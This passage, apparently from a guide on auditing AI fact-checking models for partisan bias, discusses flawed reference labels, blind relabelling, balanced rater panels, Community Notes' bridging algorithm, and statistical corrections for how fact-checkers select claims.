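Some label errors come from forcing an awkward claim into "true" or "false". Lim's draft reported that PolitiFact and the *Post* had given "completely opposite" ratings to 14 of 70 statements, which led to mocking headlines. Poynter examined the tables and found no statement that one outlet had rated at the top of a five-point scale and the other had rated in the bottom two places. The ratings looked opposite because Lim had split the scale in half, which put neighbouring ratings such as PolitiFact's "Half True" and the *Post*'s "Three Pinocchios" on different sides.

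Merging neighbouring categories can also bring crowd and expert labels into close agreement, as it did in earlier experiments described in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021). But the choice of boundary between true and false can favour one party. If 100 of A's claims and 200 of B's are half-true, counting half-truths as false widens the gap between the parties by ten points, even though no individual rating has changed. In Ostermeier's PolitiFact data, conservative commentators did slightly better than liberal ones only when Barely True wasn't counted as a bad rating. The evaluator should fix the boundary before scoring the model, then repeat the analysis with the boundary moved and with the middle categories left out.

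Fact-checkers can also slant a rating through how much weight they give each part of a compound claim. The economist David Friedman, who thinks fact-checkers lean left on polarized issues, gives two examples from PunditFact, PolitiFact's project for checking commentators. One commentator said that the people who wanted Barack Obama impeached were all white, all older and all on the far right of the Republican Party. PunditFact rated this mostly true, although about 17% of non-white respondents in the poll it cited wanted impeachment. Another commentator blamed the Federal Reserve for 40 years of flat wages. PunditFact found the part about wages largely correct but rated the claim mostly false because the economists it consulted did not blame the Fed.

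In Friedman's view, PunditFact judged the first claim by a weaker version of it and the second by its most disputable part. Friedman picked these examples and found most fact-checks accurate and uncontroversial, so the examples do not show how common the problem is. Labellers can address it with little extra work by splitting each claim into parts and rating them separately. If they need a single label, they can adopt a rule in advance, such as calling a claim false when any essential part is false, and apply it to both parties.

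Labels can also go out of date. In September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan said on Fox News that the COVID-19 virus was made in a laboratory. *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (Funke, 2020) rated the claim Pants on Fire, PolitiFact's worst rating, relying on a paper in *Nature Medicine*, the World Health Organization, Anthony Fauci and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. PolitiFact removed the article from its database in May 2021 because more people now disputed its sources' assertion that the virus could not have been manipulated.

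The rating concerned a virus built on purpose, and the article said that a natural virus could still have escaped from a laboratory studying it. Critics often say that PolitiFact got the lab leak wrong, which is therefore too broad. PolitiFact later changed its description of Yan's claim to "unsupported by evidence and in dispute", not to "true". Still, PolitiFact was originally more certain than the evidence allowed, and other fact-checkers who asked the same experts would probably have made the same mistake. Friedman adds that virologists and the officials who funded such research had a stake in the answer.

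A dataset copied from PolitiFact in early 2021 would still contain the Pants on Fire label, so a model that called Yan's claim unproven would be marked wrong, even though PolitiFact later gave roughly the same answer. Evaluators should record the date of every label, check for corrections before each audit, and keep a separate category for disputed claims.

### Relabelling with the speaker hidden

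The second check is to ask new labellers to judge a sample of the claims without knowing who made them. The sample should include claims from both parties and both "true" and "false" labels, since labellers can also favour one side by marking its false claims as true. The evaluator then compares how often the new labellers overturn the old labels for each party. In the running example, a random sample of 100 "false" labels would include about 13 wrong ones for B and none for A.

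A labeller who searches the web for a claim will quickly learn who said it and probably find the original fact-check, so someone else should collect the evidence and remove the names. When Markowitz and colleagues rechecked ten statements themselves, they at least barred published fact-checks as sources. All four researchers agreed on eight statements. On the other two, one of the four thought the evidence was too ambiguous for a "false" rating.

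Hiding the speaker's identity removes only part of the bias. In *Political Lie Detection*, the political scientist Jonathan Woon (2017) asked almost 1,200 Americans, in three waves, to judge real statements by 28 politicians. There were 70 statements in all, half from each party. Some respondents saw the speaker's name, office and party, while others saw only the statement. In the first two waves, a "true" answer counted as 1 and a "false" answer as −1. With the speaker hidden, people who shared the speaker's party scored statements with the same PolitiFact rating about 0.3 higher than people from the other party did. Naming the speaker added another 0.26 to this gap, so roughly half of it remained when the speaker was hidden.

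Woon asked a further group of respondents to guess, and they named the right party 56% of the time and the right speaker 21% of the time. They may have picked up on the topic, or they may have held different beliefs about the facts. These were ordinary people giving quick opinions, and trained labellers with evidence should do better. Still, labellers who dislike B's ideas can repeat the original errors without seeing B's name. Blind relabelling that overturns many more of B's labels than A's is strong evidence of a slant, but finding no difference is only weak evidence that the labels are fair.

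### Panels balanced by party

The third check deals with the labellers' own politics by recruiting equal numbers from each side. Allen and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate articles from the same set of 207, showing them only the headline and opening lines. They averaged the ratings within small panels that had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When raters could see the publisher's name, a panel of eight agreed with the professionals about as well as the professionals agreed with one another, and reaching that level without the name took a panel of twelve. Larger panels agreed with the professionals slightly more than the professionals agreed with one another.

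Panels were less accurate on articles that the professional fact-checkers disagreed about. A panel of 26 rated a true article higher than one that was not true at least 90% of the time when the three fact-checkers had been unanimous, but only 74% to 78% of the time when they had disagreed.

Panels judge articles better when their raters look at evidence first. The University of Michigan's *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers’ misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023) describes an experiment with 374 articles in which liberal and conservative raters disagreed less after searching for evidence or reading links that others had found. *Searching for or reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers’ misinformation judgments*, by Resnick and colleagues, reports that in the same experiment, panels of 16 or more raters who had searched for themselves predicted a journalist's rating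 better than three other journalists did.

But both studies scored the panels by their agreement with professionals, which doesn't help if the professionals themselves may be biased. To look for a slant, the evaluator needs to subtract the panel's average rating from each label and compare the differences for A's and B's claims. An overall correlation isn't enough, because slanted labels can still correlate strongly with the truth, as they do in the running example, at 0.93.

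Balancing a panel between A's and B's supporters cancels their biases only if those biases are equal and opposite. Suppose B makes a true claim. If B's supporters give it a 20% chance of being false and A's supporters give it 60%, the panel averages 40% and accepts the claim. If A's supporters are more hostile and say 90%, the average is 55% and the panel wrongly rejects the claim.

Raters can also be biased for reasons other than party loyalty. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found no sign that raters favoured statements from politicians on their own side. But they overrated statements from the Australian Labor Party relative to those from its rival, the Liberal Party, perhaps because they knew little about either party. Recruiting equal numbers of raters from each side would not have corrected this bias.

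Panels drawn from only one party can help diagnose problems with the labels. If panels of A's supporters and of B's supporters both reject a label, the label is probably wrong. If only the side that the label hurts rejects it, the label needs a closer look but may well be right. Allen and colleagues found that all-Democratic panels agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than all-Republican panels did. The fact-checkers may have leaned towards the Democrats, or the Republicans in the sample may have been worse at judging the articles. The gap also appeared on non-political articles, which a purely political slant in the labels would not easily explain. The sample was not nationally representative, so the result is weak evidence about Republicans in general.

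### Bridging: how Community Notes decides

A bridging algorithm infers raters' political differences from how they vote, then looks for verdicts that appeal to people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, which began as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short corrections to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful each correction is. X's researchers presented the method in *Birdwatch* (2022). Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) reproduced it from the public data in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*.

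1. The algorithm turns each rating into a number: 1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful and 0 for Not Helpful.
2. It keeps only notes with at least five ratings and raters who have rated at least ten notes.
3. It looks for the values that best predict the ratings from this formula:

   predicted rating = baseline + note intercept + rater leniency + (note viewpoint × rater viewpoint)

4. It compares each note's intercept with a cut-off. X shows a note publicly if its intercept is high enough.

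The viewpoint term accounts for support that comes from political sympathy. It is the product of the note's and the rater's viewpoints, so it raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The intercept is the approval that remains after adjusting for sympathy and the raters' general leniency.

For example, suppose A's supporters have a viewpoint of −1 and B's supporters have a viewpoint of +1. The baseline is 0.3, leniency is zero, the cut-off is 0.4, and four in five raters support B.

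| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Note intercept | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note viewpoint | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Predicted rating from A's supporters | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Predicted rating from B's supporters | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average rating | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Shown publicly? | Yes | No |

On a simple average both notes would do well. The algorithm rejects the second because almost all its support comes from one side.

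The algorithm's input doesn't include raters' party affiliations, but in the United States the viewpoints it estimates still split along party lines. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had viewpoints with one sign, and 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members had viewpoints with the opposite sign.

The drawback is that most notes never get a verdict. Of the notes written by March 2025 that called a post misleading, 12% reached Helpful status, 3% reached Not Helpful, and 85% stayed unresolved. Some of the unresolved notes had too few ratings, while others had plenty but only from one side. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that a separate filter also holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarized. The problem is worst for contested subjects. During the 2024 US presidential election, 7% of election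 notes reached Helpful status, compared with 15% of all notes in the same weeks. The figure for notes about scams and impersonation was 39%.

Loosening the cut-off would include more political notes, but ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) warns of a "paradox of consensus", in which showing more notes could erode the trust the system depends on.

An auditor who used only the resolved notes as labels would therefore have a test set with many scams and few election claims. A model that was fair about scams but biased about elections could easily pass. Treating posts without a visible note as true would be worse, because most of the missing notes are merely unresolved. A Helpful note also does not always mean the post is false. In R Street's data, human writers alleged a factual error in 58% of their notes and complained of missing context about as often.

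Raters can also coordinate their votes. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that reached Helpful status in about three hours and lost it within about a day, after the account it corrected asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote it down. Researchers found at least twenty more such appeals from that channel and a second one.

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by applying the same formula to paid labellers, who rate claims assigned at random instead of choosing their own. The evaluator should keep claims that still split the labellers along party lines in the audit, but report the model's results on them separately. Even a bridged label shows only that people who usually disagree have agreed, and it can still be wrong if both sides make the same mistake.

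### Why an outlet's rating is not a label

Labelling claims one by one is slow, so researchers sometimes rate the outlet instead and treat everything from a low-rated outlet as false. Allen and colleagues argue that such ratings are too coarse to judge single articles, because the quality of an outlet's articles varies a great deal. When members of the public rate outlets, they also give unfamiliar ones low ratings, whether or not those outlets are accurate.

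Suppose that 60% of claims from low-rated outlets are false, compared with 10% of claims from other outlets. Party A takes 200 of its 1,000 claims from low-rated outlets and party B takes 600, so the true base rates are still 20% and 40%. If every claim from a low-rated outlet is labelled false and every other claim true, 200 of A's claims and 600 of B's are labelled false. A's apparent base rate stays at 20% while B's rises to 60%, so the difference between the parties doubles from 20 points to 40.

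With outlet ratings as the reference labels, a perfect model appears to catch only 60% of either party's false claims. A model that uses only the outlet's name gets a perfect score, even though it wrongly flags 240 of B's 600 true claims (40%) and 80 of A's 800 (10%). Outlet ratings can help describe what kinds of sources a group relies on, but testing a model's verdicts on claims requires labels for the claims themselves.

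## Correcting for which claims were chosen for checking

Even if every label is correct, the labels cover only the claims that fact-checkers chose to check. Uneven selection can create an apparent gap in accuracy between equally truthful parties or hide a real one, and the right correction depends on how the fact-checkers selected claims.

### How fact-checkers choose claims

*Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) says that staff choose claims to check by asking whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it might leave a misleading impression, whether it is significant and likely to be repeated, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. None of these questions is about party, but the ones about misleading impressions and doubt favour claims that sound false.

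When Ostermeier published his count in 2011, Adair replied that liberals were also complaining of bias that week, over ratings of an interview with President Obama. The MinnPost columnist who printed the reply in *Politifact responds to U researcher’s anti-GOP bias claim* (2011) didn't accept that complaints from both sides show fairness, but he also thought Ostermeier's numbers fell short of proof. He was right that to prove selection bias, a critic would have to show that PolitiFact checks Republican claims while ignoring similar Democratic ones.

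Two years later the Center for Media and Public Affairs at George Mason University counted 100 PolitiFact ratings from Obama's second term. PolitiFact had rated 52% of the Republican claims and 24% of the Democratic ones mostly or entirely false. Adair answered, "We are journalists, not social scientists," in an email quoted in Poynter's *Study*. He said PolitiFact did not seek to measure which party told more falsehoods. That is a fair defence of a newsroom, but it is also a reason not to treat PolitiFact's ratings as a survey of each party's claims.

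The staff of FactCheck.org, a project of the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, try to spend equal time on Republican and Democratic claims. They review statements from both parties in the same venues, such as Sunday talk shows, campaign advertisements and floor debates. According to *Our Process*, last updated in December 2025, they ask the speaker for evidence when a statement looks doubtful, and drop the statement if the evidence shows it is accurate. Nearly everything they publish is therefore about a false or misleading claim, whichever party made it.

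For an outlet like this, the share of checked claims that are false can't be used to compare the parties' accuracy, but the number of checks of each party might be. Suppose the staff read all 1,000 claims from each party in the running example and catch one false claim in ten. They would publish 20 articles about A and 40 about B, the same two-to-one ratio as the parties' actual rates of false claims. Comparing the counts works only if the staff read equal amounts from each party and are equally likely to notice each party's falsehoods.

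In practice, the number of claims that fact-checkers examine varies by party. Eugene Kiely of FactCheck.org told RJI, a journalism institute at the University of Missouri, that Republicans had held more seats in Congress and so made more statements. He also thought his staff had probably written more about Democratic advertisements in 2010, when Democrats were fighting to keep the House and made exaggerated claims. Fact-checkers also tend to skip claims that most people would recognise as false, and to spend less time on claims they have already checked, so a party that repeats one falsehood fifty times may get only one article about it.

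The preference for checking doubtful claims extends beyond newsrooms that conservatives distrust. Check Your Fact, which the conservative Daily Caller founded, looks for claims that are "extremely misleading or surprising", according to its *Our Methodology*. This preference becomes a problem when fact-checkers apply it more strongly to one party than to the other.

### How selection creates a gap or hides one

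Suppose first that the parties are equally truthful, and each makes 200 false claims out of 1,000. The fact-checkers' verdicts are all correct. They check 5% of all true claims, 10% of A's false claims and 20% of B's false claims, perhaps because they know B's weak spots better.

In the running example, suppose a developer building a test set picks 30 false and 30 true claims from each party to keep the set balanced.

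| | Equal parties: A | Equal parties: B | Running example: A | Running example: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims made | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| False claims chosen | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) | 30 (15%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| True claims made | 800 | 800 | 800 | 600 |
| True claims chosen | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) | 30 (3.75%) | 30 (5%) |
| Share of chosen claims that are false | 33% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Selection has produced a 17-point gap between the equal parties and erased a real 20-point gap between the unequal ones. One relation covers both cases:

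odds of falsehood among chosen claims = odds among all claims × selection ratio

The odds are the number of false claims divided by the number of true ones. The selection ratio is the share of false claims chosen divided by the share of true claims chosen. Multiplying the two gives the odds among chosen claims. For the equal parties, the odds among all claims are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The selection ratio is 2 for A and 4 for B, so the odds among chosen claims are 0.5 and 1, which means that 33% of A's chosen claims and 50% of B's are false. Fact-checkers can favour false claims to any degree without reversing which party has the higher share of them, as long as the selection ratio is the same for both.

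The balanced test set is a poor guide to how often each party is wrong, but it can still measure how often a judge is wrong about true claims and about false ones. The even-handed judge from the running example would on average catch 24 of the 30 false claims from each party and flag 3 of the 30 true ones. This gives the correct detection rate (80%) and false-alarm rate (10%), provided the developer drew the false and the true claims at random within each party. But precision comes out too high, at 89% for both parties, when it is 67% for A and 84% for B among all their claims.

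### The argument between Uscinski and Amazeen

Scholars have argued over whether fact-checking can support any general conclusions. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, criticised fact-checkers for treating statements that contain several facts as a single fact, and for rating predictions. They traced both habits to a belief that facts are never open to interpretation, which leaves fact-checkers able to see a politician's disagreement only as a lie.

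Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler also condemned the way fact-checkers select statements, but then made the same mistake themselves. According to Amazeen, they took examples from organisations that do not check facts regularly or consistently, and gave no figures for some of their criticisms. Amazeen offered a study in which fact-checkers agreed closely with one another. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain such agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts, claims about the future, and contestable claims about causes.

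Amazeen is right about the examples. Critics who went looking for bad fact-checks can show that they exist but not how common they are, and the same limit applies to fact-checkers who go looking for falsehoods. High agreement between outlets, however, doesn't rule out biased selection, since two outlets could ignore the same kind of Democratic falsehood and agree on everything else.

Uscinski's distinction between kinds of claim matters when comparing parties, though neither side pointed this out. If most of B's worst claims are economic forecasts, an outlet that refuses to rate forecasts will make B look more truthful than an outlet that rates them. Before comparing parties, an evaluator should say which kinds of claim the base rates cover.

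### Do fact-checkers check Republicans more often?

The best data on how fact-checkers in the United States choose what to check show how often PolitiFact checks each politician. In *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2025) counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress in each year from 2018 to 2021, which gave 2,170 observations. Earlier studies had often started from politicians whom fact-checkers had already picked. Greene and colleagues also included members with no checks, because comparing how much attention each party gets requires counting them too.

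Members averaged 0.38 checks per year. Most had none, and a fifth of the members accounted for 90% of the total. Senator Bernie Sanders alone had more checks than all the members from 22 states combined. PolitiFact checked no member from Arkansas, Nebraska, South Dakota or Wyoming in the four years.

The researchers then used regression to estimate the effect of party, controlling for leadership, mentions in Associated Press stories, activity on Facebook, years in Congress, the toxicity of a member's posts and the share of links to low-quality news sites. Being a Republican was associated with 0.033 more checks a year (95% confidence interval −0.094 to 0.160), and adding controls for state and year barely changed the estimate. Prominence mattered far more. Leaders, a category that included recent presidential candidates, received 1.945 more checks a year (interval 1.030 to 2.860), and members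 with more news coverage also received more.

Farnsworth and Lichter found something similar when they analyzed PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The legislators with more than one checked statement were disproportionately influential members or likely 2016 presidential candidates. They also tended to be more ideologically extreme than their party's median.

The result is evidence against the charge that PolitiFact targets Republicans in Congress, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that there is no difference between the parties. Relative to the average of 0.38 checks, the interval runs from 25% fewer checks for Republicans to about 40% more. The data also leave out everyone outside Congress, including Donald Trump, who was president for most of the period.

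Greene and colleagues conclude that PolitiFact's way of selecting claims is unlikely to bias measures built on its ratings. Their data do not support that conclusion, because equal numbers of checks do not show that claims were selected in the same way. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, and fact-checkers check 60 from each. If they check 20 false and 40 true claims from party A, but 40 false and 20 true claims from party B, then 33% of A's checked claims and 67% of B's are false, even though the parties are equally accurate.

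The finding about prominence also matters for AI developers. Greene and colleagues note that a model built on PolitiFact's data may be poor at judging the claims of obscure politicians if those politicians make different kinds of claims. A test set drawn from the same archive would probably not reveal this weakness.

### Comparing what was published with what was available

Researchers who study media bias have faced the same difficulty for decades, since they can read the stories that journalists ran but not the ones that journalists passed over. Groeling and Kernell (1998), in *Is Network News Coverage of the President Biased?*, avoided this problem by studying a kind of story that can be listed in full. American television networks commission polls on whether the public approves of the president, and an archive keeps the results whether or not the network broadcasts them. The researchers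 compared the archived polls with the ones the networks broadcast from 1990 to 1995.

| Network | Approval polls taken | Approval polls broadcast | Share broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS | 106 | 32 | 30% |
| NBC | 64 | 43 | 67% |
| ABC | 71 | 20 | 28% |

The researchers found that ABC was more likely to report a fall in presidential approval than a rise. In their simpler model, each further point of decline raised the odds of a report on a given day by about 11%, while a rise had no clear effect. NBC and CBS also favoured bad news when the change was small, as most changes were, but they readily reported large rises. The researchers found no significant difference between the treatment of George H. W. Bush, a Republican, and Bill Clinton, a Democrat, so the networks seem to have preferred bad news about any president.

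The list of polls could itself be biased, because a network could choose to commission a poll when it expected bad news. Groeling and Kernell tested for this by using Gallup's regular polls as an outside measure of the president's standing. They found weaker signs of bias in the decision to poll than in the decision to report.

Groeling later repeated the exercise for 1997 to early 2008 and added Fox News. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* reports that party did seem to matter this time. CBS was 35% less likely to report a five-point drop than a five-point rise for Clinton, but 33% more likely to report the drop for George W. Bush. Fox's *Special Report* showed the opposite pattern, being 67% less likely to report a rise than a fall for Clinton and 36% more likely to report the rise for Bush. The strength of the statistical evidence varied between networks. Even if every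 poll they aired was accurate, viewers of the two channels would form different ideas of how popular each president was.

When no list of unpublished stories exists, researchers can use an outside measure of events instead. *Partisan Bias in Economic News* (Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder, 2010) compared the official unemployment rate with the share of articles that mentioned unemployment each month in 101 American newspapers between 1996 and 2005. It classified each newspaper by the candidates it had endorsed. When unemployment was one percentage point higher, strongly pro-Republican newspapers ran about 10% more stories about it under Clinton than under George W. Bush, while strongly pro-Democratic newspapers ran about 7% fewer.

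This method measures only the difference between the two kinds of newspaper. The data covered just two presidents, and other events could have crowded out economic news under one of them, so the researchers could not say which papers gave unemployment the right amount of space. The pattern also did not hold for every subject. Coverage of the budget deficit followed the politics of a paper's readers more than its endorsements, and coverage of inflation followed neither.

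The transcript of a televised debate is the closest equivalent in fact-checking to the networks' archive of polls. Both sides speak for similar lengths of time, and everything they say is on record. An evaluator can list every checkable claim, mark the ones that each fact-checker chose, and have labellers rate the rest without seeing the speaker's name. If fact-checkers checked B's false claims more often than equally important false claims from A, the MinnPost columnist would have his proof.

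### Sampling speech at random

The cleanest remedy is to sample claims at random instead of relying on fact-checkers' choices. The evaluator picks a population, such as all floor speeches in Congress in one year, and splits the transcripts into separate claims. People who cannot see the speaker's party remove opinions and anything else that cannot be checked. Labellers then rate every claim in a random sample of the rest, including the dull ones.

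In the running example, a random sample of 200 claims from each party would estimate the 20-point difference to within about 9 points. Getting within 5 points would take about 615 claims from each party. Checking that many would be a lot of work, much of it spent confirming that speakers cited the right bill numbers.

Greene and colleagues suggest a less demanding step, in which fact-checkers also check a random sample of representatives, stratified by state and seniority. This would spread attention beyond famous politicians, but it would not remove bias in the choice of claims unless the fact-checkers also drew each representative's statements at random. Greene and colleagues also suggest that fact-checkers document the statements they considered and the criteria they applied, which may be more useful to an evaluator. FactCheck.org's staff already go through transcripts systematically,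 so a log of the claims they dropped would supply many of the true claims missing from their archive.

Random sampling works only if the transcripts cover the places where politicians make their false claims. If a party makes its most extreme false claims in fundraising emails, a sample of floor speeches will miss them. Random sampling also gives a remark that ten people heard the same weight as one that ten million heard. An evaluator who cares about public harm can weight claims by audience size, but should also report the unweighted figures, because weighting may change the result.

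### Weighting the checked claims

If the claims have already been collected, the evaluator can weight each one by the inverse of its probability of selection. A claim that had a one in twenty chance of being selected then counts as twenty claims. The calculation for the example of the equally truthful parties goes as follows.

| | Claims chosen | Chance of selection | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
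| A's false claims | 20 | 10% | 10 | 200 |
| A's true claims | 40 | 5% | 20 | 800 |
| B's false claims | 40 | 20% | 5 | 200 |
| B's true claims | 40 | 5% | 20 | 800 |

The weighted share of false claims is 20% for both parties, and the false gap of 17 points disappears.

The example supplies the selection probabilities, but a real evaluator has to estimate them, usually by matching published checks to transcripts and seeing which features of a claim predict selection. Suppose the evaluator in the example looks only at party and finds that fact-checkers chose 60 of A's 1,000 claims and 80 of B's 1,000. Each checked claim from A then gets a weight of 16.7, and each one from B gets a weight of 12.5. The weighted shares are still 33% and 50%, because all the checked claims from a given party have the same weight.

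Weighting works when the evaluator has measured everything that links selection to truth, so that among claims with the same measured features, false ones are no more likely to be chosen than true ones. The speaker's prominence, the venue and the topic are easy to record. How doubtful a claim sounds is harder to measure but matters most, because fact-checkers look for claims that sound wrong. The evaluator can approximate this by asking raters who don't know the speaker to judge both the chosen claims and the rest. Fact-checkers who know the subject will still notice things these raters miss.

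The method also requires every claim in the population to have some chance of selection. Weighting cannot make PolitiFact's archive represent the members of Congress it never checked. And if some claims have only a tiny chance of selection, the few of them that are checked will get very large weights and dominate the result.

An evaluator who controls the selection avoids most of these problems. The evaluator could randomly choose half of the doubtful-sounding claims and 5% of the others, then weight each chosen claim by 2 in the first group and by 20 in the second. The sample would include many claims that are likely to be false, and the evaluator would know each claim's exact chance of being chosen.

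### Correcting for verification bias

Medical researchers met a related problem, called verification bias, when they evaluated screening tests. Doctors order a biopsy for most patients whose screening test is positive and for few of those whose test is negative. A study restricted to patients who had a biopsy will therefore leave out most of the cancers that the test missed, and overstate the share of cancers that the test catches.

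It can arise whenever an AI model rates every claim and people check a larger share of the claims the model flags than of those it passes. In the running example with the even-handed judge, suppose that human checkers check half of the flagged claims from each party, along with 5% of the claims from A that the judge passed as true and 25% of those from B.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims verified | 120 of 240 | 190 of 380 |
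| False claims among them | 80 | 160 |
| Passed claims verified | 38 of 760 | 155 of 620 |
| False claims among them | 2 | 20 |
| Apparent detection rate | 98% | 89% |
| Apparent false-alarm rate | 53% | 18% |

The true rates are 80% and 10% for both parties, but using only the verified claims would make the judge look far harsher on A.

The standard remedy, often called the Begg–Greenes correction, uses the verified claims to estimate what the unverified ones would have shown:

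1. Find the share of verified claims that are false, separately for flagged and passed claims. For A, these shares are 80 of 120 and 2 of 38.
2. Apply those shares to all the claims that the judge flagged or passed. Two thirds of A's 240 flagged claims is 160, and 2/38 of its 760 passed claims is 40.
3. Recalculate the error rates from the totals. The judge caught 160 of A's 200 false claims, or 80%, and flagged 80 of its 800 true ones, or 10%.

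The same steps give 80% and 10% for B.

The correction assumes that, for a given party and verdict, the claims people verified are typical of those they did not. This assumption would fail if checkers read through the passed claims and verified only the ones that looked wrong. Choosing which claims to verify at random within each combination of party and verdict justifies the assumption.

Even then the estimate can be fragile. The figure for A depends on two false claims among the 38 passed claims that people verified. If the sample had happened to include four, the corrected detection rate would have been 67% instead of 80%, and if it had included one, 89%. Evaluators tend to spend their time on flagged claims because mistakes there are embarrassing, but they would usually learn more about the detection rate by checking more of the passed claims.

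Precision needs no correction here, as long as people choose at random which flagged claims to verify. The balanced test set had the opposite problem, because its error rates were correct but its precision was misleading.

### Bounds when nobody knows how the claims were chosen

Evaluators often have an archive of verdicts but no information about how the claims were selected. They can still work out how far the truth could lie from the published figures, using an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed for missing data in general.

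Without assumptions about the unchecked claims, the limits are nearly useless. In the example of the equally truthful parties, fact-checkers found 20 false claims among the 60 they checked from A. A's base rate of false claims would be 2% if all 940 unchecked claims were true and 96% if they were all false. For B, with 40 false claims among the 80 checked, the range is 4% to 96%.

An assumption about the selection ratio narrows the range. Suppose the evaluator assumes that false claims are between one and four times as likely to be chosen for checking as true ones. Dividing the odds that a checked claim is false by 1 and by 4 gives a base rate of false claims between 11% and 33% for A, and between 20% and 50% for B. These ranges overlap, so the evaluator cannot say which party makes more false claims. If the evaluator also assumes that the ratio is the same for both parties, B has the higher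 base rate at every value of the ratio. In this example, both that assumption and the resulting conclusion are wrong.

The same reasoning shows how uneven selection would have to be to explain a gap in actual ratings. In the George Mason count, the odds of a false-side rating were 52 to 48 for Republicans and 24 to 76 for Democrats, a ratio of about 3.4. If the parties were equally truthful and the ratings were sound, PolitiFact's preference for false claims over true ones would have to be 3.4 times as strong for Republicans as for Democrats. That bias would be heavy but not impossible. The sample is also only 100 ratings. If they were split about evenly between the parties, sampling error alone gives the ratio a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 8, and a preference 1.5 times as strong would be easy to believe.

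Checking a small random sample of the claims that PolitiFact's staff passed over would do more to settle the argument than adding further assumptions. In the example of the equally truthful parties, checking 100 randomly chosen claims from each party's unchecked ones would typically give an estimate of about 20% for both base rates, give or take 7 points. The archive alone allowed almost anything from 2% to 96%.

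## Measuring whether the groups really differ in accuracy

Researchers who ask whether one political group is less accurate than another usually count shared links, flagged posts or survey answers, because checking a random sample of claims is slow. Turning these counts into a base rate takes some care.

### What a base-rate estimate needs

The evaluator first has to define the population of claims by specifying who made them, on which platform or in which venue, about what, and in which months. "Republican claims" is too vague, because it could cover anything from floor speeches to posts by anonymous supporters.

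The estimate also needs a denominator. Suppose party A makes 3,000 claims in a year, 20% of them false, while party B makes 1,000, 40% of them false. A has made 600 false claims and B only 400, so a count of falsehoods would make the more accurate party look worse. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, a scathing article about claims of anti-conservative bias, describes an early analysis by the commentator Richard Hanania that had no denominator. Hanania listed 22 accounts that Twitter had suspended, 21 of which had supported Donald Trump. Without knowing how many accounts on each side broke the rules, we can't tell from that list whether Twitter was biased.

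It also matters whether the rate counts claims or speakers. Suppose 20 of B's 100 speakers make 20 claims each, all false, and the other 80 make 600 claims in total, all true. B's base rate of false claims is 40%, even though 80% of its speakers have said nothing false.

Finally, neither side should control the labels, which is a reason to prefer balanced panels or bridging to the ratings of a single newsroom.

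### Links shared by Twitter users in 2020

In October 2020, Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags and drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2024, and MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes them.

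To find out whether the two groups behaved differently before the suspensions, the researchers looked at the news sites each user linked to in the month before the election. They used 60 sites, the 20 most visited in each of three categories: mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. Because conservatives could object to those ratings, 970 members of the public, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, also rated the sites. Based on the public's ratings, the median Trump-hashtag user shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-hashtag user, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* The Trump group still shared far more such links when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings.

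Counting bad links is the right way to explain suspensions, since a platform may punish each offence. But the count has the denominator problem when used to estimate a base rate, because the Trump group might have posted more links overall. The researchers also reported that the sites this group linked to were less trustworthy on average, which posting more of everything would not explain.

The researchers then simulated a neutral policy in which every low-quality link carries a 1% risk of suspension, whoever shares it. In the passage that Techdirt quotes, this policy suspends 2.41 times as many Trump-hashtag users as Biden-hashtag users when the balanced panel defines low quality. Twitter's actual ratio was 4.4, but the difference can't be attributed to bias, because the simulated ratio depends heavily on the assumed risk. For example, if one user shares 50 low-quality links and another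 shares 200, a 1% risk per link gives them a 39% and an 87% chance of suspension, a ratio of 2.2. At a 0.1% risk, their chances are 5% and 18%, a ratio of 3.7. The simulation shows that a neutral rule would produce a large gap, but not that Twitter followed such a rule, and the researchers do not say it did. They also estimated that the Trump group contained more automated accounts, which Twitter had separate reasons to remove.

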